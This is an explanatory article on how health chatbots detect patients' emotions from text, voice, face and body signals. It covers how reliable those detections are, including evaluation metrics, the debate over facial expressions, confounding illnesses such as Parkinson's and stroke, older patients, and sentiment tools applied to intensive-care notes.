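# Emotion and sentiment detection in health chatbots: how reliable it is and when it should be used

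## How a health chatbot detects emotion and what it does with the result

A health chatbot is a program that talks with patients about their health, in writing or in speech. Some remind people to take their tablets, some collect a medical history before an appointment, and some deliver exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Some also estimate how the patient feels and change what they do as a result. Emotion detection means any automatic estimate of this kind, whether from the patient's words, voice or face. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard named the research field behind it, affective computing, in 1997. In *Emotionally adaptive support*, Schlicher, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the field's path from laboratory work with healthy volunteers to apps for people with depression and anxiety.

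### Sentiment, emotion, mood, distress, depression and crisis

People often use words such as "sentiment" and "emotion" interchangeably, but a detector built for one may be useless for the other. *The ethical aspects of integrating sentiment and emotion analysis in chatbots* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2024) defines sentiment analysis as deciding whether a writer's view of something is positive, negative or neutral. Naming an emotion, such as anger or joy, is a further step. Suppose a patient writes, "The nurse was lovely, but I've been low since the funeral three weeks ago and I cried again this morning." A sentiment detector could correctly label the patient's view of the nurse as positive without identifying the patient's sadness.

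| Term | Meaning | Reading of the patient's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive, negative or neutral wording | Warm about the nurse, negative about the rest; possibly "neutral" overall |
| Emotion | A brief feeling, usually about something | Sadness this morning, about a death |
| Mood | A feeling state that lasts hours to weeks | Low for three weeks |
| Distress | Suffering that may call for help, with or without a mental disorder | Present |
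| Depression | A disorder that a clinician diagnoses from a set of symptoms and their duration | Open: low mood and crying fit, but they also fit ordinary grief |
| Crisis | Signs of suicide risk, self-harm or another emergency | None in this sentence |

One row of the table can't be inferred from another. For example, a furious complaint about a late prescription is strongly negative but may involve no distress that needs a response. A calm message from someone who has put their papers in order and given their cat to a neighbour contains almost no negative words, but a clinician would want to ask about suicide.

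### One message, three methods

A message such as "I'm fine, I just didn't sleep again, no point bothering the doctor" is harder to interpret. Someone who knows the writer might hear tiredness, a run of bad nights and a reluctance to ask for help. But the writer might also be sleeping badly because of hot weather, and be right that there is no need to see a doctor.

The simplest method is a word list. Nielsen (2011), in *A new ANEW*, built one for Twitter posts of 2,477 words and phrases, which he scored by hand from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). A program looks up every word of a message and adds the values. Only two of the twelve words in the message appear in the copy of the list hosted by Apache, the open-source software foundation. "Fine" counts +2 and "no" counts −1, so the total is +1, or about 0.08 per word, which is mildly positive. The list includes "bother", "bothered"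 and "bothers", each at −2, but not "bothering". A program that reduced words to their stems before the lookup would find a match, and the total would be −1 instead.

The same arithmetic produces other odd scores. The sentence about the funeral scores zero because "lovely" (+3) cancels "funeral" (−1) and "cried" (−2). Nielsen's method ignores negation, so "I'm not fine" scores +2, the same as "I'm fine". Medical language causes further errors because "negative" scores −2 and "positive" +2, so a clear biopsy reported as "negative" counts as bad news. The method does better on average than these cases suggest. Across 1,000 tweets, Nielsen found a correlation of 0.56 between the list's scores and the average judgement of ten human raters. Anyone can also check a score by hand, which isn't possible with the newer methods.

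A trained classifier replaces the hand-made scores with learned ones. Developers collect texts, pay people to label them, and let an algorithm adjust a large set of numerical weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new message the classifier computes a score *z* for each emotion and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

*p*(emotion *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

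Suppose the shares for the message about not sleeping are 0.48 for neutral, 0.31 for sadness, 0.14 for joy and 0.07 for everything else. Most programs record only the label with the highest share, "neutral", and discard the 0.31 for sadness unless the developer chose to store it.

A classifier can learn that "no point" tends to accompany low mood, which a list of single words would miss, but only if its training texts include such cases. Denecke and Gabarron observe that the training data often come from social media and that most available resources are unrelated to mental health, let alone depression. Many classifiers also process one message at a time, so they cannot use earlier messages to work out what a word like "again" refers to.

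A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It takes the whole conversation as input, so it can connect "again" with a complaint about sleep from two days earlier. If a developer instructs it to describe the writer's state, a current model will usually identify the repeated insomnia and the reluctance to see a doctor, and treat "I'm fine" as possibly untrue. But it has no information about the patient beyond the conversation. Pain, grief or a new water tablet could each be keeping the patient awake, and some people habitually say "no point bothering the doctor" without meaning much by it. The model can also make the opposite error from the word list and interpret a practical remark as despair.

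Many current chatbots generate a reply without first labelling the user's emotion, so any judgement about that emotion is implicit in the reply. For example, "That sounds exhausting, how many nights is it now?" implies that the user is tired and has had several bad nights. There is no separate label for a nurse or an auditor to inspect, and no threshold to adjust. A developer can ask the model for a label afterwards or run a classifier alongside the chatbot, but either label may differ from the judgement that shaped the reply. Measuring the accuracy of these labels may therefore reveal little about how the chatbot interpreted the patient's emotions during the conversation.

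### Voice, face and body signals

Systems that detect emotion from sound or images first extract measurable features from the recording and then assign them to a class such as anger or sadness, as Denecke, Vaaheesan and Arulnathan (2020) explain in *A Mental Health Chatbot for Regulating Emotions (SERMO)*.

Voice analysis uses pitch, speaking rate, pauses and the distribution of energy across sound frequencies. Older systems calculate a fixed set of these features, while newer ones use neural networks that have learned general patterns from large collections of speech. Facial analysis either locates points such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows in each video frame and measures the distances and angles between them, or uses a neural network that learns features directly from the image. Wearable sensors add heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises with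 sweat. Schlicher and colleagues report that heart-rate variability and skin conductance track arousal and stress closely. These signals are useful but limited, since climbing stairs also raises the heart rate.

If the patient spoke the sleepless message aloud, such a system might register a slow, flat "I'm fine" followed by a long pause. Text lacks these signals, but a person with a heavy cold can sound the same, and psychologists dispute how far any such signal reveals a feeling. In work that Schlicher and colleagues cite, background noise and echo lowered the share of emotions that a system recognised by up to 20%. Systems that combine words, voice and face generally do better than those that use only one.

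### Three ways of describing a feeling

A developer first has to decide what form the detector's output will take. The most common choice is a short list of categories. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise), and many systems use these or a close variant. Categories are easy to label and easy for a chatbot to act on, but the detector can only choose from the list. The feeling in "no point bothering the doctor" is perhaps best described as resignation, which is not one of Ekman's six, so a detector built on that list has to label the message as sadness, neutral or something less accurate.

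The second approach places a feeling on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to activated; some researchers add dominance, the sense of being in control. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* rates more than 20,000 English words from 0 to 1 on each of the three scales. The sleepless message could reasonably be rated as somewhat unpleasant, low in arousal and low in dominance. These scales capture small changes from day to day, which suits a mood record, but they miss distinctions that matter for care. For example, fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, but a chatbot should respond to them differently.

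Appraisal dimensions describe how the person judges the situation: whether it helps or blocks their goals, who caused it, how certain the outcome is, and whether they can cope. Here, the message contains a recurring problem and a judgement that seeking help would achieve nothing. This is the most useful of the three descriptions for a chatbot because it suggests what to ask next, such as why there would be no point in seeking help. It also requires the most inference. Patients rarely state an appraisal outright, and two people who label the same message may well infer different ones.

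### From a reading to a response

*Towards Emotion-Sensitive Conversational User Interfaces in Healthcare Applications* (Denecke, May and Deng, 2019) describes an early design for a health chatbot, covering each step from input to reply. The work was motivated by feedback on Ana, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before music therapy. People who had tried Ana liked being able to type freely but wanted a better reaction when they wrote that they were not feeling well.

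In the design, the patient types a sentence in German and a parser turns it into a tree that joins words into phrases and phrases into the sentence. A neural network works up the tree from the words and adjusts the strength of the emotion at each junction. For example, "very" strengthens "pleasant", and "not" then reverses the meaning of the pair, a step that Nielsen's addition leaves out. There are seven such networks, one each for disgust, joy, surprise, anger, fear, sadness and contempt, and each returns a strength of low, medium or high. The chatbot looks up the replies that fit the resulting profile and picks one at random, so that the conversation sounds less mechanical. The three researchers had not yet tested this concept. To train the networks, they planned to have people annotate 100 sentences for each emotion.

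The working prototype that followed, a German-language chatbot called SERMO that uses CBT methods, was simpler. Denecke and colleagues went back to a word list because they had no German training data. The program discards emotion words that follow a negation, counts the remaining matches for fear, anger, grief, sadness and joy, names the emotion with the most matches, and asks the user whether that is right. If it finds no match or no clear winner, it asks the user to choose. On 50 statements from a German depression forum, the method reached an accuracy of 81% and returned no emotion for six of them. The researchers give "There is no sunshine inside of me" as an example of a sentence that a list of emotion words cannot handle. The confirmation step is the best part of the design because the patient can overrule the program before it acts, though it helps least with people who say they are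 fine when they are not.

Chatbots put a reading to four main uses, and the cost of a mistake rises from the first to the last.

The mildest use of a detected emotion is to set the tone of the reply. Wysa and Replika, two commercial chatbots, adjust their tone to the user's apparent feelings. If a chatbot misreads a tired person and gives a breezy answer, the answer is annoying, but the person can object in the next message.

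A chatbot can also use the detected emotion to choose content. SERMO suggests distracting activities to a grieving user and asks a frightened user to turn the thought behind the fear into a positive one. If the chatbot misreads the emotion, the content it chooses wastes the patient's time and can take the place of a question that someone needed to ask. For example, a relaxation exercise does little for a man who cannot sleep because heart failure leaves him breathless when he lies down.

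When a chatbot saves the emotions it detects, its errors stay in the record. SERMO keeps a diary of events and emotions, and Denecke, May and Deng wanted eMMA, an assistant for people who take regular medication, to store the concerns it recognised for the next talk with the doctor. A clinician who sees only a month of mildly positive scores could not tell if half of them came from the word "fine".

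Escalation, which means passing a conversation or an alert to a human, carries the highest stakes. As planned, eMMA would suggest that patients contact their doctor if they had serious concerns or symptoms. The psychologists and psychotherapists who tried SERMO wanted the therapist to receive an alert when a conversation points to risk. If the chatbot misses a real risk, nobody comes to help. A false alarm may bring an unwanted call or an ambulance, and the patient may confide less afterwards.

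A single misreading can affect all four uses of the result. If a chatbot relies on the word list's score of +1 for the message about sleeplessness, it replies cheerfully, doesn't ask about sleep, records a good day in the diary, and sends no alert.

Hwang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management*, searched four databases for studies from January 2011 to October 2024 and found 66 that used AI to help adults manage a long-term illness such as diabetes, asthma, cancer or chronic pain. Fourteen of the 66 (21%) dealt with emotional self-management, compared with 45 for medical tasks and 27 for behaviour such as diet and exercise, with some studies in more than one group. Not all 14 involved emotion detection. Six of the studies were about motivating patients, and one system classed as emotional support is an animated assistant that displays emotions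 on its own face. The clearest case of detection is HeartMan, a system for people with heart failure that uses voice and heart rate to estimate whether the patient feels motivated, anxious or depressed. Another program searches the messages of an online cancer support group for signs of psychosocial concerns and recommends resources.

The review covers physical illness, so it leaves out most mental health chatbots, for which emotion detection is better suited. Denecke and Gabarron drew on a literature review that had found 15 chatbots for depression. Some of the chatbots had reduced symptoms, but no study had separated the effect of the emotion analysis from that of the therapy exercises.

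### What counts as a correct reading

Researchers measure how often a detector is wrong by comparing its results with a reference label. This label may be the person's own report, as when SERMO asks the user to confirm an emotion. It may also be an observer's rating, like the scores that ten strangers gave each of Nielsen's tweets. Researchers can also use a clinical assessment, such as a diagnostic interview or a validated questionnaire like the PHQ-9, which asks about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks.

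A stranger's rating, the patient's own report and a clinical scale can disagree about the same patient without any of them being wrong. A stranger might rate a message about not sleeping as neutral, while the patient who wrote it reports feeling fed up and the PHQ-9 indicates moderate depression. Schlicher and colleagues point out that clinical scales measure how severe symptoms are over time, whereas emotion models capture a moment. A detector that agrees well with strangers' ratings therefore needs separate testing to show whether it also tracks what patients feel or identifies who is ill.

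Once a reference label is in place, four measures do most of the work:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right.
- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the detector flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

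The same definitions apply to messages. Accuracy, the figure that papers and vendors quote most readily, is misleading when one kind of case is much more common than the others. For example, a set of 1,000 messages might contain 950 neutral ones and 50 that express distress. Detector A never flags anything. Detector B flags 40 of the distressed messages and mistakenly flags 95 of the neutral ones.

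| Measure | Detector A (flags nothing) | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 950 of 1,000 = 95% | 895 of 1,000 = 89.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0 of 50 = 0% | 40 of 50 = 80% |
| Specificity | 950 of 950 = 100% | 855 of 950 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | No flags, so no value | 40 of 135 = 30% |

Detector A has the higher accuracy but is worthless. Detector B finds four in five distressed messages, but seven in ten of its alerts are false, and that proportion grows as the condition gets rarer. Many papers therefore report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is 0.43 for Detector B. Hwang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.89 for HeartMan's psychological profiles. Without knowing how common each profile was among the patients, a reader cannot tell whether that figure is impressive or close to what always guessing the same profile would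 achieve.

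## Why words, voice and face do not settle how a patient feels

A detector's step from a recording to a feeling depends on four claims, which developers seldom spell out:

1. People who have a certain feeling usually give a typical signal of it, such as a frown, a flat voice or a sad word.
2. People seldom give that signal when they do not have the feeling.
3. Both of these hold across cultures and ages, and in people who are ill.
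4. The labels that observers attach to a recording match what the person in it felt.

A developer who trains a detector on patients' own reports of their feelings does not need the last claim, but few developers can do this because most large collections of emotional speech and text have only observers' labels. This section begins with the evidence on faces because psychologists have tested the link between signal and feeling most thoroughly there.

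### How often the expected face appears

Each of Ekman's six basic emotions has a proposed facial expression. For sadness, the inner eyebrows rise and draw together and the corners of the mouth turn down. For anger, the brows lower and the eyelids and lips tighten. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that people make these faces when they have these feelings. Its first author, Lisa Feldman Barrett, is a leading critic of the idea and argues that the brain constructs each emotion from context and past experience. But the review's main figures come from a meta-analysis by two other psychologists, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, and the defenders of basic emotions accept those figures as a starting point.

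In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or an object that should evoke an emotion, ask them what they feel, and code their facial movements muscle by muscle. Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion averaged 0.31. Barrett and colleagues call this weak evidence, on a scale where 70% to 90% would count as strong. The expected expressions still appear more often than chance would predict, so people do sometimes scowl because they are angry, but angry people more often do something else with their faces.

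A later version of the meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), used stricter criteria. The average co-occurrence between an emotion and its predicted facial expression was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included.

Textbook facial expressions seem more common than they are because people produce them on request. When researchers ask volunteers to pose an emotion, the poses match these expressions much better than spontaneous faces do. A detector trained on posed photographs therefore learns how people believe they look when they feel an emotion. Skilled posing also varies when actors respond to detailed scenarios. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of such performances and found that, of 13 emotion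 categories, actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency.

### What else produces the same signal

A detector starts from the signal and works back to the feeling, so it also matters how often the signal occurs without the feeling. Most of the studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed do not report this. The gap is more serious than it sounds, as a small calculation shows. Let *b* be the share of moments in which a patient is sad, *s* the share of sad moments with a sad face, and *f* the share of other moments with the same face. Then the positive predictive value of a sad face is

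*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a patient is sad in 10% of the recorded moments and shows a sad face in 22% of those. If the same face also appears in 2% of the other moments, the patient is sad 55% of the time the face appears. If it appears in 10% of the other moments, that figure drops to 20%. Telling which figure is right requires knowing how often the face appears when the patient is not sad, and a camera cannot provide that rate just by measuring facial movements perfectly.

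Barrett and colleagues give examples of expressions that arise for reasons other than the emotion usually linked to them. One is the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people take for a sure sign of real happiness. In one group of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 smiled this way, all while interacting with other people. In another group of winners, 25 of 119 did. Whether the fighter was facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. A patient who smiles at a nurse, or at a friendly animated character on a tablet, may also be smiling out of politeness.

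Body sensors have the same problem. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay level during anger, and it also rises in many other states. This is compatible with the close link between skin conductance and arousal that Schlicher and colleagues report. A sensor may detect that a patient is worked up but not whether the patient is frightened, angry or delighted.

### The replies from defenders of basic emotions

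In *Mapping the Passions*, published alongside the review, Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner argue that the review tested a poor model of emotional expression, with only six emotions and a fixed facial expression for each. They say people distinguish dozens of emotions and show them through blends of face, body and voice. The failure of the six-emotion model therefore doesn't show how much an analysis of more emotions and signals could detect.

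Witkower, Rule and Tracy interpret the numbers differently. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), they point out that the associations in the 2021 meta-analysis are up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also think the true figures are higher, because Durán and Fernández-Dols left out some relevant work, including studies that compare the same person at different moments.

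This second reply supports a scientific theory well but does little to justify using a detector. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in social psychology, where most effects are small, but it means that the face accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the feeling. A reading of one patient on one morning could therefore easily be wrong. Comparing people with themselves is more useful in practice. A chatbot that talks with the same patient every day could learn how that patient normally looks and sounds, which a one-off test cannot do.

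*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) has since tested the first reply using 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, from births and funerals to practical jokes. The participants chose from 34 emotions to describe their reactions. Human raters and a neural network described the faces in far more detail than Ekman's six categories allow. Several of the researchers work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software.

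When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a video, they could predict the average feeling well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single person's recording, the correlation with the average feeling was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. These figures are lower partly because people feel different things about the same video, so they do not directly measure how well a person's face matches their own feelings. The researchers say this match is hard to estimate because they don't know how consistently people report their own emotions, but they reject the view that facial movements are diagnostic of an emotional state. Their material was also unusually favourable, because the instructions told participants to use their faces expressively and the average age was 32 in the English-language survey and 38 in the Japanese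 one.

Researchers disagree about how many emotions a face or a self-report can distinguish. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how different statistical methods produce very different counts, and reports a criticism that one of Cowen's methods tends to recover the categories that the researchers put in. The two camps were still arguing in late 2025, when *Beyond Right and Wrong Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025) proposed that their theories answer different questions and could complement each other. A clinic doesn't need to wait for them to agree because, on the evidence of both sides, one person's face at one moment is a weak guide to what that person feels.

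### Good enough to prompt a question

One can accept most of this and still defend emotion detection on practical grounds. A health chatbot only needs a hint good enough to justify asking patients how they feel, and an unnecessary "You sound a bit tired today, is that right?" takes a few seconds to answer. On this view, even the 20% in the calculation above could be acceptable, because one in five questions would be useful.

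This is a good reason to ask patients how they feel, but a weaker reason to use a detector. A chatbot that waited for the expected facial expression before asking would miss roughly four out of five emotional episodes. Combining the face with words and voice should help, though people who hide their feelings tend to hide them in all three. A chatbot can also ask every patient every day without a detector. A detector is worth adding only if it finds something the routine question misses, such as a patient who answers "fine" but has been speaking more slowly all week.

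The argument also applies only if the chatbot asks the patient, so it does not justify a system that writes "sad" into a record or alerts the patient's daughter without checking with the patient first.

### Across cultures

Cowen and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on one country's faces would work in another. A model fitted to American reactions failed to predict Japanese feelings (the correlation was 0.01), mostly because the intensity of expressions differed. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. When the researchers rescaled the expressions within each country, by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the correlation rose to 0.67.

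So the faces had similar meanings in both countries, and the model failed because it treated restrained expressions as a lack of feeling. Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether facial expressions mean the same thing across cultures. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports close similarity across cultures for 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression, including pain, distress and tiredness. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in the same faces.

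The Japanese result matters for health care because illness can also make facial expressions more restrained. Rescaling might help with these patients too, if the system knows each patient's baseline. But it can only work when the usual pattern is still present in a weaker form, and some illnesses disrupt the pattern itself.

### Illnesses that imitate or hide emotion

Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies of healthy adults and children and of people blind from birth. So even the weak link they found comes from people whose facial muscles and speech work normally, whereas many health chatbot users have an illness that affects one or the other.

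Parkinson's disease is a clear example of a condition that can hide how a patient feels. It makes movements slower and smaller, including those of the face, so the person blinks less and smiles less readily, which neurologists call hypomimia or a "masked" face. Speech often becomes quiet and monotonous. A man with Parkinson's may be enjoying a conversation but show little sign of it in his face or voice. Strangers can take him for bored or unhappy, and a detector trained on strangers' labels is likely to repeat their mistake.

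A developer could reduce false alarms by having the software ignore a flat voice or face in patients with Parkinson's, but this would also hide some real cases of depression, which is common in the disease and can also slow speech and reduce facial movement. Researchers have also built programs that use facial movement and speech to help identify Parkinson's, so the same measurements can serve as evidence of a movement disorder or of low mood, depending on what the developer set out to find. Written words are more reliable here because the disease does not flatten them as it does a voice.

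After a stroke, some people have sudden bouts of crying or laughing that they cannot control and that are out of proportion to what they feel, or unrelated to it. Neurologists call this pseudobulbar affect or emotionalism, and it also occurs in multiple sclerosis and motor neurone disease. A woman with this condition might burst into tears when a chatbot mentions her grandson, yet feel no particular sadness. A detector would probably report sadness with high confidence, because tears and sobs are among the clearest signals of it. A clinician would ask whether the crying matches how she feels. It may well, because depression is also common after stroke.

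Stroke can also make a patient's face, voice and words harder to interpret. Weakness on one side of the face pulls the mouth out of line, which distorts the distances that facial software measures. Damage to the right half of the brain can flatten the tone of speech, and aphasia, a loss of language, can cause a person to use the wrong words or say very little.

Breathlessness looks and sounds much like anxiety. People with heart failure or chronic lung disease may speak in short phrases, pause for breath, and have a fast pulse. They may also be anxious, since struggling for air is frightening. But breathlessness that is new or getting worse needs medical attention soon, and a system that labels only emotions has no label for it.

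Pain can look like anger or disgust. A person in pain typically lowers the brows and tightens the eyelids, which are both part of the proposed anger face, and may raise the upper lip, which is part of the proposed disgust face. A patient whose hip hurts when they get up to fetch the tablet could therefore look angry.

Apathy in dementia is hard to recognise, even for people who know the patient. An apathetic person starts fewer conversations, gives short answers and loses interest in old hobbies, often without feeling sad about it. This resembles depression, and the two can occur together. Asking the patient is also less reliable in dementia, because someone who cannot remember the past week cannot summarise how it felt, and some people are unaware of how much they have changed. Clinicians who assess depression in dementia therefore also interview a relative or carer, which a chatbot alone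 with the patient cannot do.

All this is standard clinical knowledge. Measuring how much each illness adds to a particular detector's error rate requires testing the detector on patients, not just healthy volunteers.

### How distress shows in later life

A program that searches for sad words can miss depression, especially in older adults. Clinicians can diagnose major depression in someone who never reports sadness, because loss of interest or pleasure can be the core symptom instead. Older adults are more likely than younger ones to be depressed in this way. They may say that they have given up gardening, that food has no taste or that they can't be bothered with visitors, but deny feeling low if asked.

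Some older people with depression talk about physical complaints, such as poor sleep, tiredness, constipation and aches, or worry about their memory. These complaints are ambiguous because older people also have more illnesses that cause them, and a better algorithm cannot remove that ambiguity. A chatbot that treats every mention of tiredness as a sign of depression will flag a large share of its users, but one that ignores physical complaints will miss people who report nothing else. Psychiatrists had the same problem when they wrote depression questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks about sleep, energy and appetite, all of which physical illness can disturb. The Geriatric Depression Scale largely avoids bodily symptoms and asks instead whether people are satisfied with their lives, have dropped activities, and feel that their life is empty.

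Many older patients also understate how bad they feel. Some were brought up not to complain, some regard depression as shameful, and some fear that an honest answer will put them in a care home. But plenty of older people say plainly that they are sad, so a chatbot shouldn't assume that every older patient who seems cheerful is hiding something. When a patient says they are "fine", asking what they have stopped doing lately is probably more informative than analysing that word more closely.

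### Older voices and older listeners

Some evidence suggests that age alone does little to weaken the emotion a voice conveys. In *Age differences in vocal emotion perception*, Sen, Isaacowitz and Schirmer (2018) recorded ten younger and ten older speakers saying neutrally worded sentences in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice. An acoustic analysis showed that both groups' recordings conveyed the intended emotion about equally well.

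This is evidence against the idea that software must fail on anyone over 65, but the evidence is narrow. The speakers expressed four emotions on purpose, and deliberate expressions tend to be clearer and more stereotyped than spontaneous ones. Ten older speakers are also too few to represent the range of voices among people who use a health service. The tests on voice and face recordings give direct evidence on whether detectors make more errors on older adults.

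Sen and colleagues also played the recordings to 163 listeners, aged 19 to 34 or 60 to 85, and the older listeners were worse at naming the emotions. This result concerns how well older people recognise emotion in others, not how well a machine recognises emotion in older people. There is enough research on listeners and viewers to support meta-analyses, such as Gonçalves, Fernandes and colleagues (2018), *Effects of age on the identification of emotions in facial expressions*. A vendor or critic would be wrong to cite such work as evidence about emotion detection in older patients, unless older people had labelled the training data.

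### What observers' labels measure

A detector that learned from observers who misread a signal would be of limited use, even if the signal were strong, specific and unaffected by illness. Barrett and colleagues say that researchers have no fully objective measure of an emotion, so every study that checks observers' judgements is comparing them with other judgements. They object to calling this agreement "accuracy". When a chatbot tells patients how they feel, the natural check is the patients' own view, although this is also imperfect because some people are unaware of an emotion or cannot put it into words.

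For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 of their own written posts and marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or "neutral". Other people and five large language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for a perfect match), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

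The language models did better overall than the human readers, with an average F1 score of 0.40. Readers who shared the post author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. For grief and sadness, though, the similar readers did as well as the models or better. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better, but they too have only the text of the post. No post author was over 59. If a shared background helps people recognise each other's emotions, a data set labelled by students is a doubtful basis for judging the messages of 80-year-olds.

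Results are similar for chatbot conversations. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) collected customer service chats in a Wizard of Oz study, where a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is automatic. It then compared the participants' own emotion labels with those of outside annotators. Agreement averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators repeatedly read participants as neutral when they had reported annoyance, even though customers have less reason than patients to hide it.

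El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, traced what this disagreement does to a detector of emotion in speech. They trained models on observers' ratings of podcast recordings and tested them on two other collections. In MuSE, people talked freely and rated their own valence and arousal straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and rated themselves later, while watching the recordings. The researchers scored the match with the concordance correlation coefficient:

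CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages. A score of 1 means the ratings are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the score also falls when one set is consistently higher or more spread out than the other.

| Collection and scale | Observers against speakers | Speech model against observers | Speech model against speakers |
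|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On the natural speech in MuSE, the model had learned to predict how agitated a speaker sounded to others, which was almost unrelated to how agitated the speaker felt. A developer who tested it only against observers' ratings would have seen a respectable 0.48 and missed the problem. The acted recordings also hide the problem, because the actors' ratings of themselves agreed more closely with observers' ratings. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is because the actors rated themselves while watching the recordings, much as an observer would.

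Their most encouraging result is that the best model estimated valence well when people talked about things that mattered to them personally. The researchers had a language model score each passage's personal importance to the speaker from 1 to 5. For the passages with the highest score, the best model's estimates of valence matched the speakers' own reports at 0.8 in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP. At the two lowest levels, the match in MuSE was close to zero. The result needs repeating, because the researchers checked only a tenth of the language model's scores by hand. If it holds, a chatbot would do better to draw conclusions from what a patient says about a husband's illness than from remarks about the weather. The result would still apply only to whether the patient feels good or bad, not to how agitated the patient is, because the researchers left arousal out of this analysis as too unreliable.

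## Tests of emotion detection from text

Text has one advantage over a face or a voice because people can write down how they feel. A sentence such as "I was frightened all night" needs little interpretation. Text tools can therefore score very well, but their scores depend heavily on the kind of text and on who supplied the reference label. The best tools sort financial news into good and bad almost without error. They do much worse at picking out anxious writers in health-care text, and they often fail to name the emotion a writer had in mind.

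### Medical language

Other sentiment tools also misread "positive" and "negative" test results, as Nielsen's word list does, because developers built most of them for product reviews, news and social media. In *Sentiment analysis of medical record notes for lung cancer patients*, Elbers, La and colleagues (2023) rescored another general word list for medical use before applying it to patients' records.

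The problem goes well beyond "positive" and "negative". Weissman, Ungar and colleagues (2019), in *Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods*, ran six tools, including Nielsen's word list, on 793,725 notes that staff at a Boston hospital had written during 41,283 hospital stays involving intensive care. Some of the most frequent "emotional" words from one of the lists had little to do with emotion:

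| Word | Score | Appearances | Usual meaning in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Negative | 658,808 | A symptom that staff check routinely |
| Patient | Positive | 588,213 | The person in the bed |
| Right | Positive | 383,482 | A side of the body |
| Support | Positive | 325,814 | A ventilator, or comfort for the family |
| bs | Negative | 259,638 | Breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar |

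The word lists covered only 5% to 20% of the words in a typical set of notes, so a few misread words could determine the score. On the median day, one tool rated 71% of the sentiment in a patient's notes as positive, while another rated 9% as positive. In most cases, more positive wording was associated with slightly more pain. Weissman and colleagues advised against using any of the six tools for decisions at the bedside.

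For four of the six tools, notes scored as more positive went with a lower risk of death on the same day, even after the researchers allowed for how ill the patient was. But a severity score already contains most of the information in the sentiment scores. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) reports that among 27,477 intensive care patients, adding the sentiment of nursing notes to a severity score raised the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.809 to 0.819. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk of death than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

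These notes record what staff thought about a patient's condition, so they can't show how well a tool detects the patient's own feelings. But patients use the same vocabulary when they talk to a chatbot. Someone with arthritis who answers a daily question about pain will use the word "pain" every day, and a word list that counts "pain" as negative will rate them as unhappy all month, whatever their mood.

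*Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues, 2026) compared a doctor-written list of 175 words and phrases with language models trained on medical text. Five clinicians first read 300 notes and judged whether the writer of each thought the patient was improving or deteriorating. All five gave the same answer on only 17 of the doctors' notes. The language models were right on 14 of these (82%) and the word list on 6 (35%). Across all 300 notes the clinicians barely agreed (kappa 0.19), so most of the other notes had no reliable answer to score the models against.

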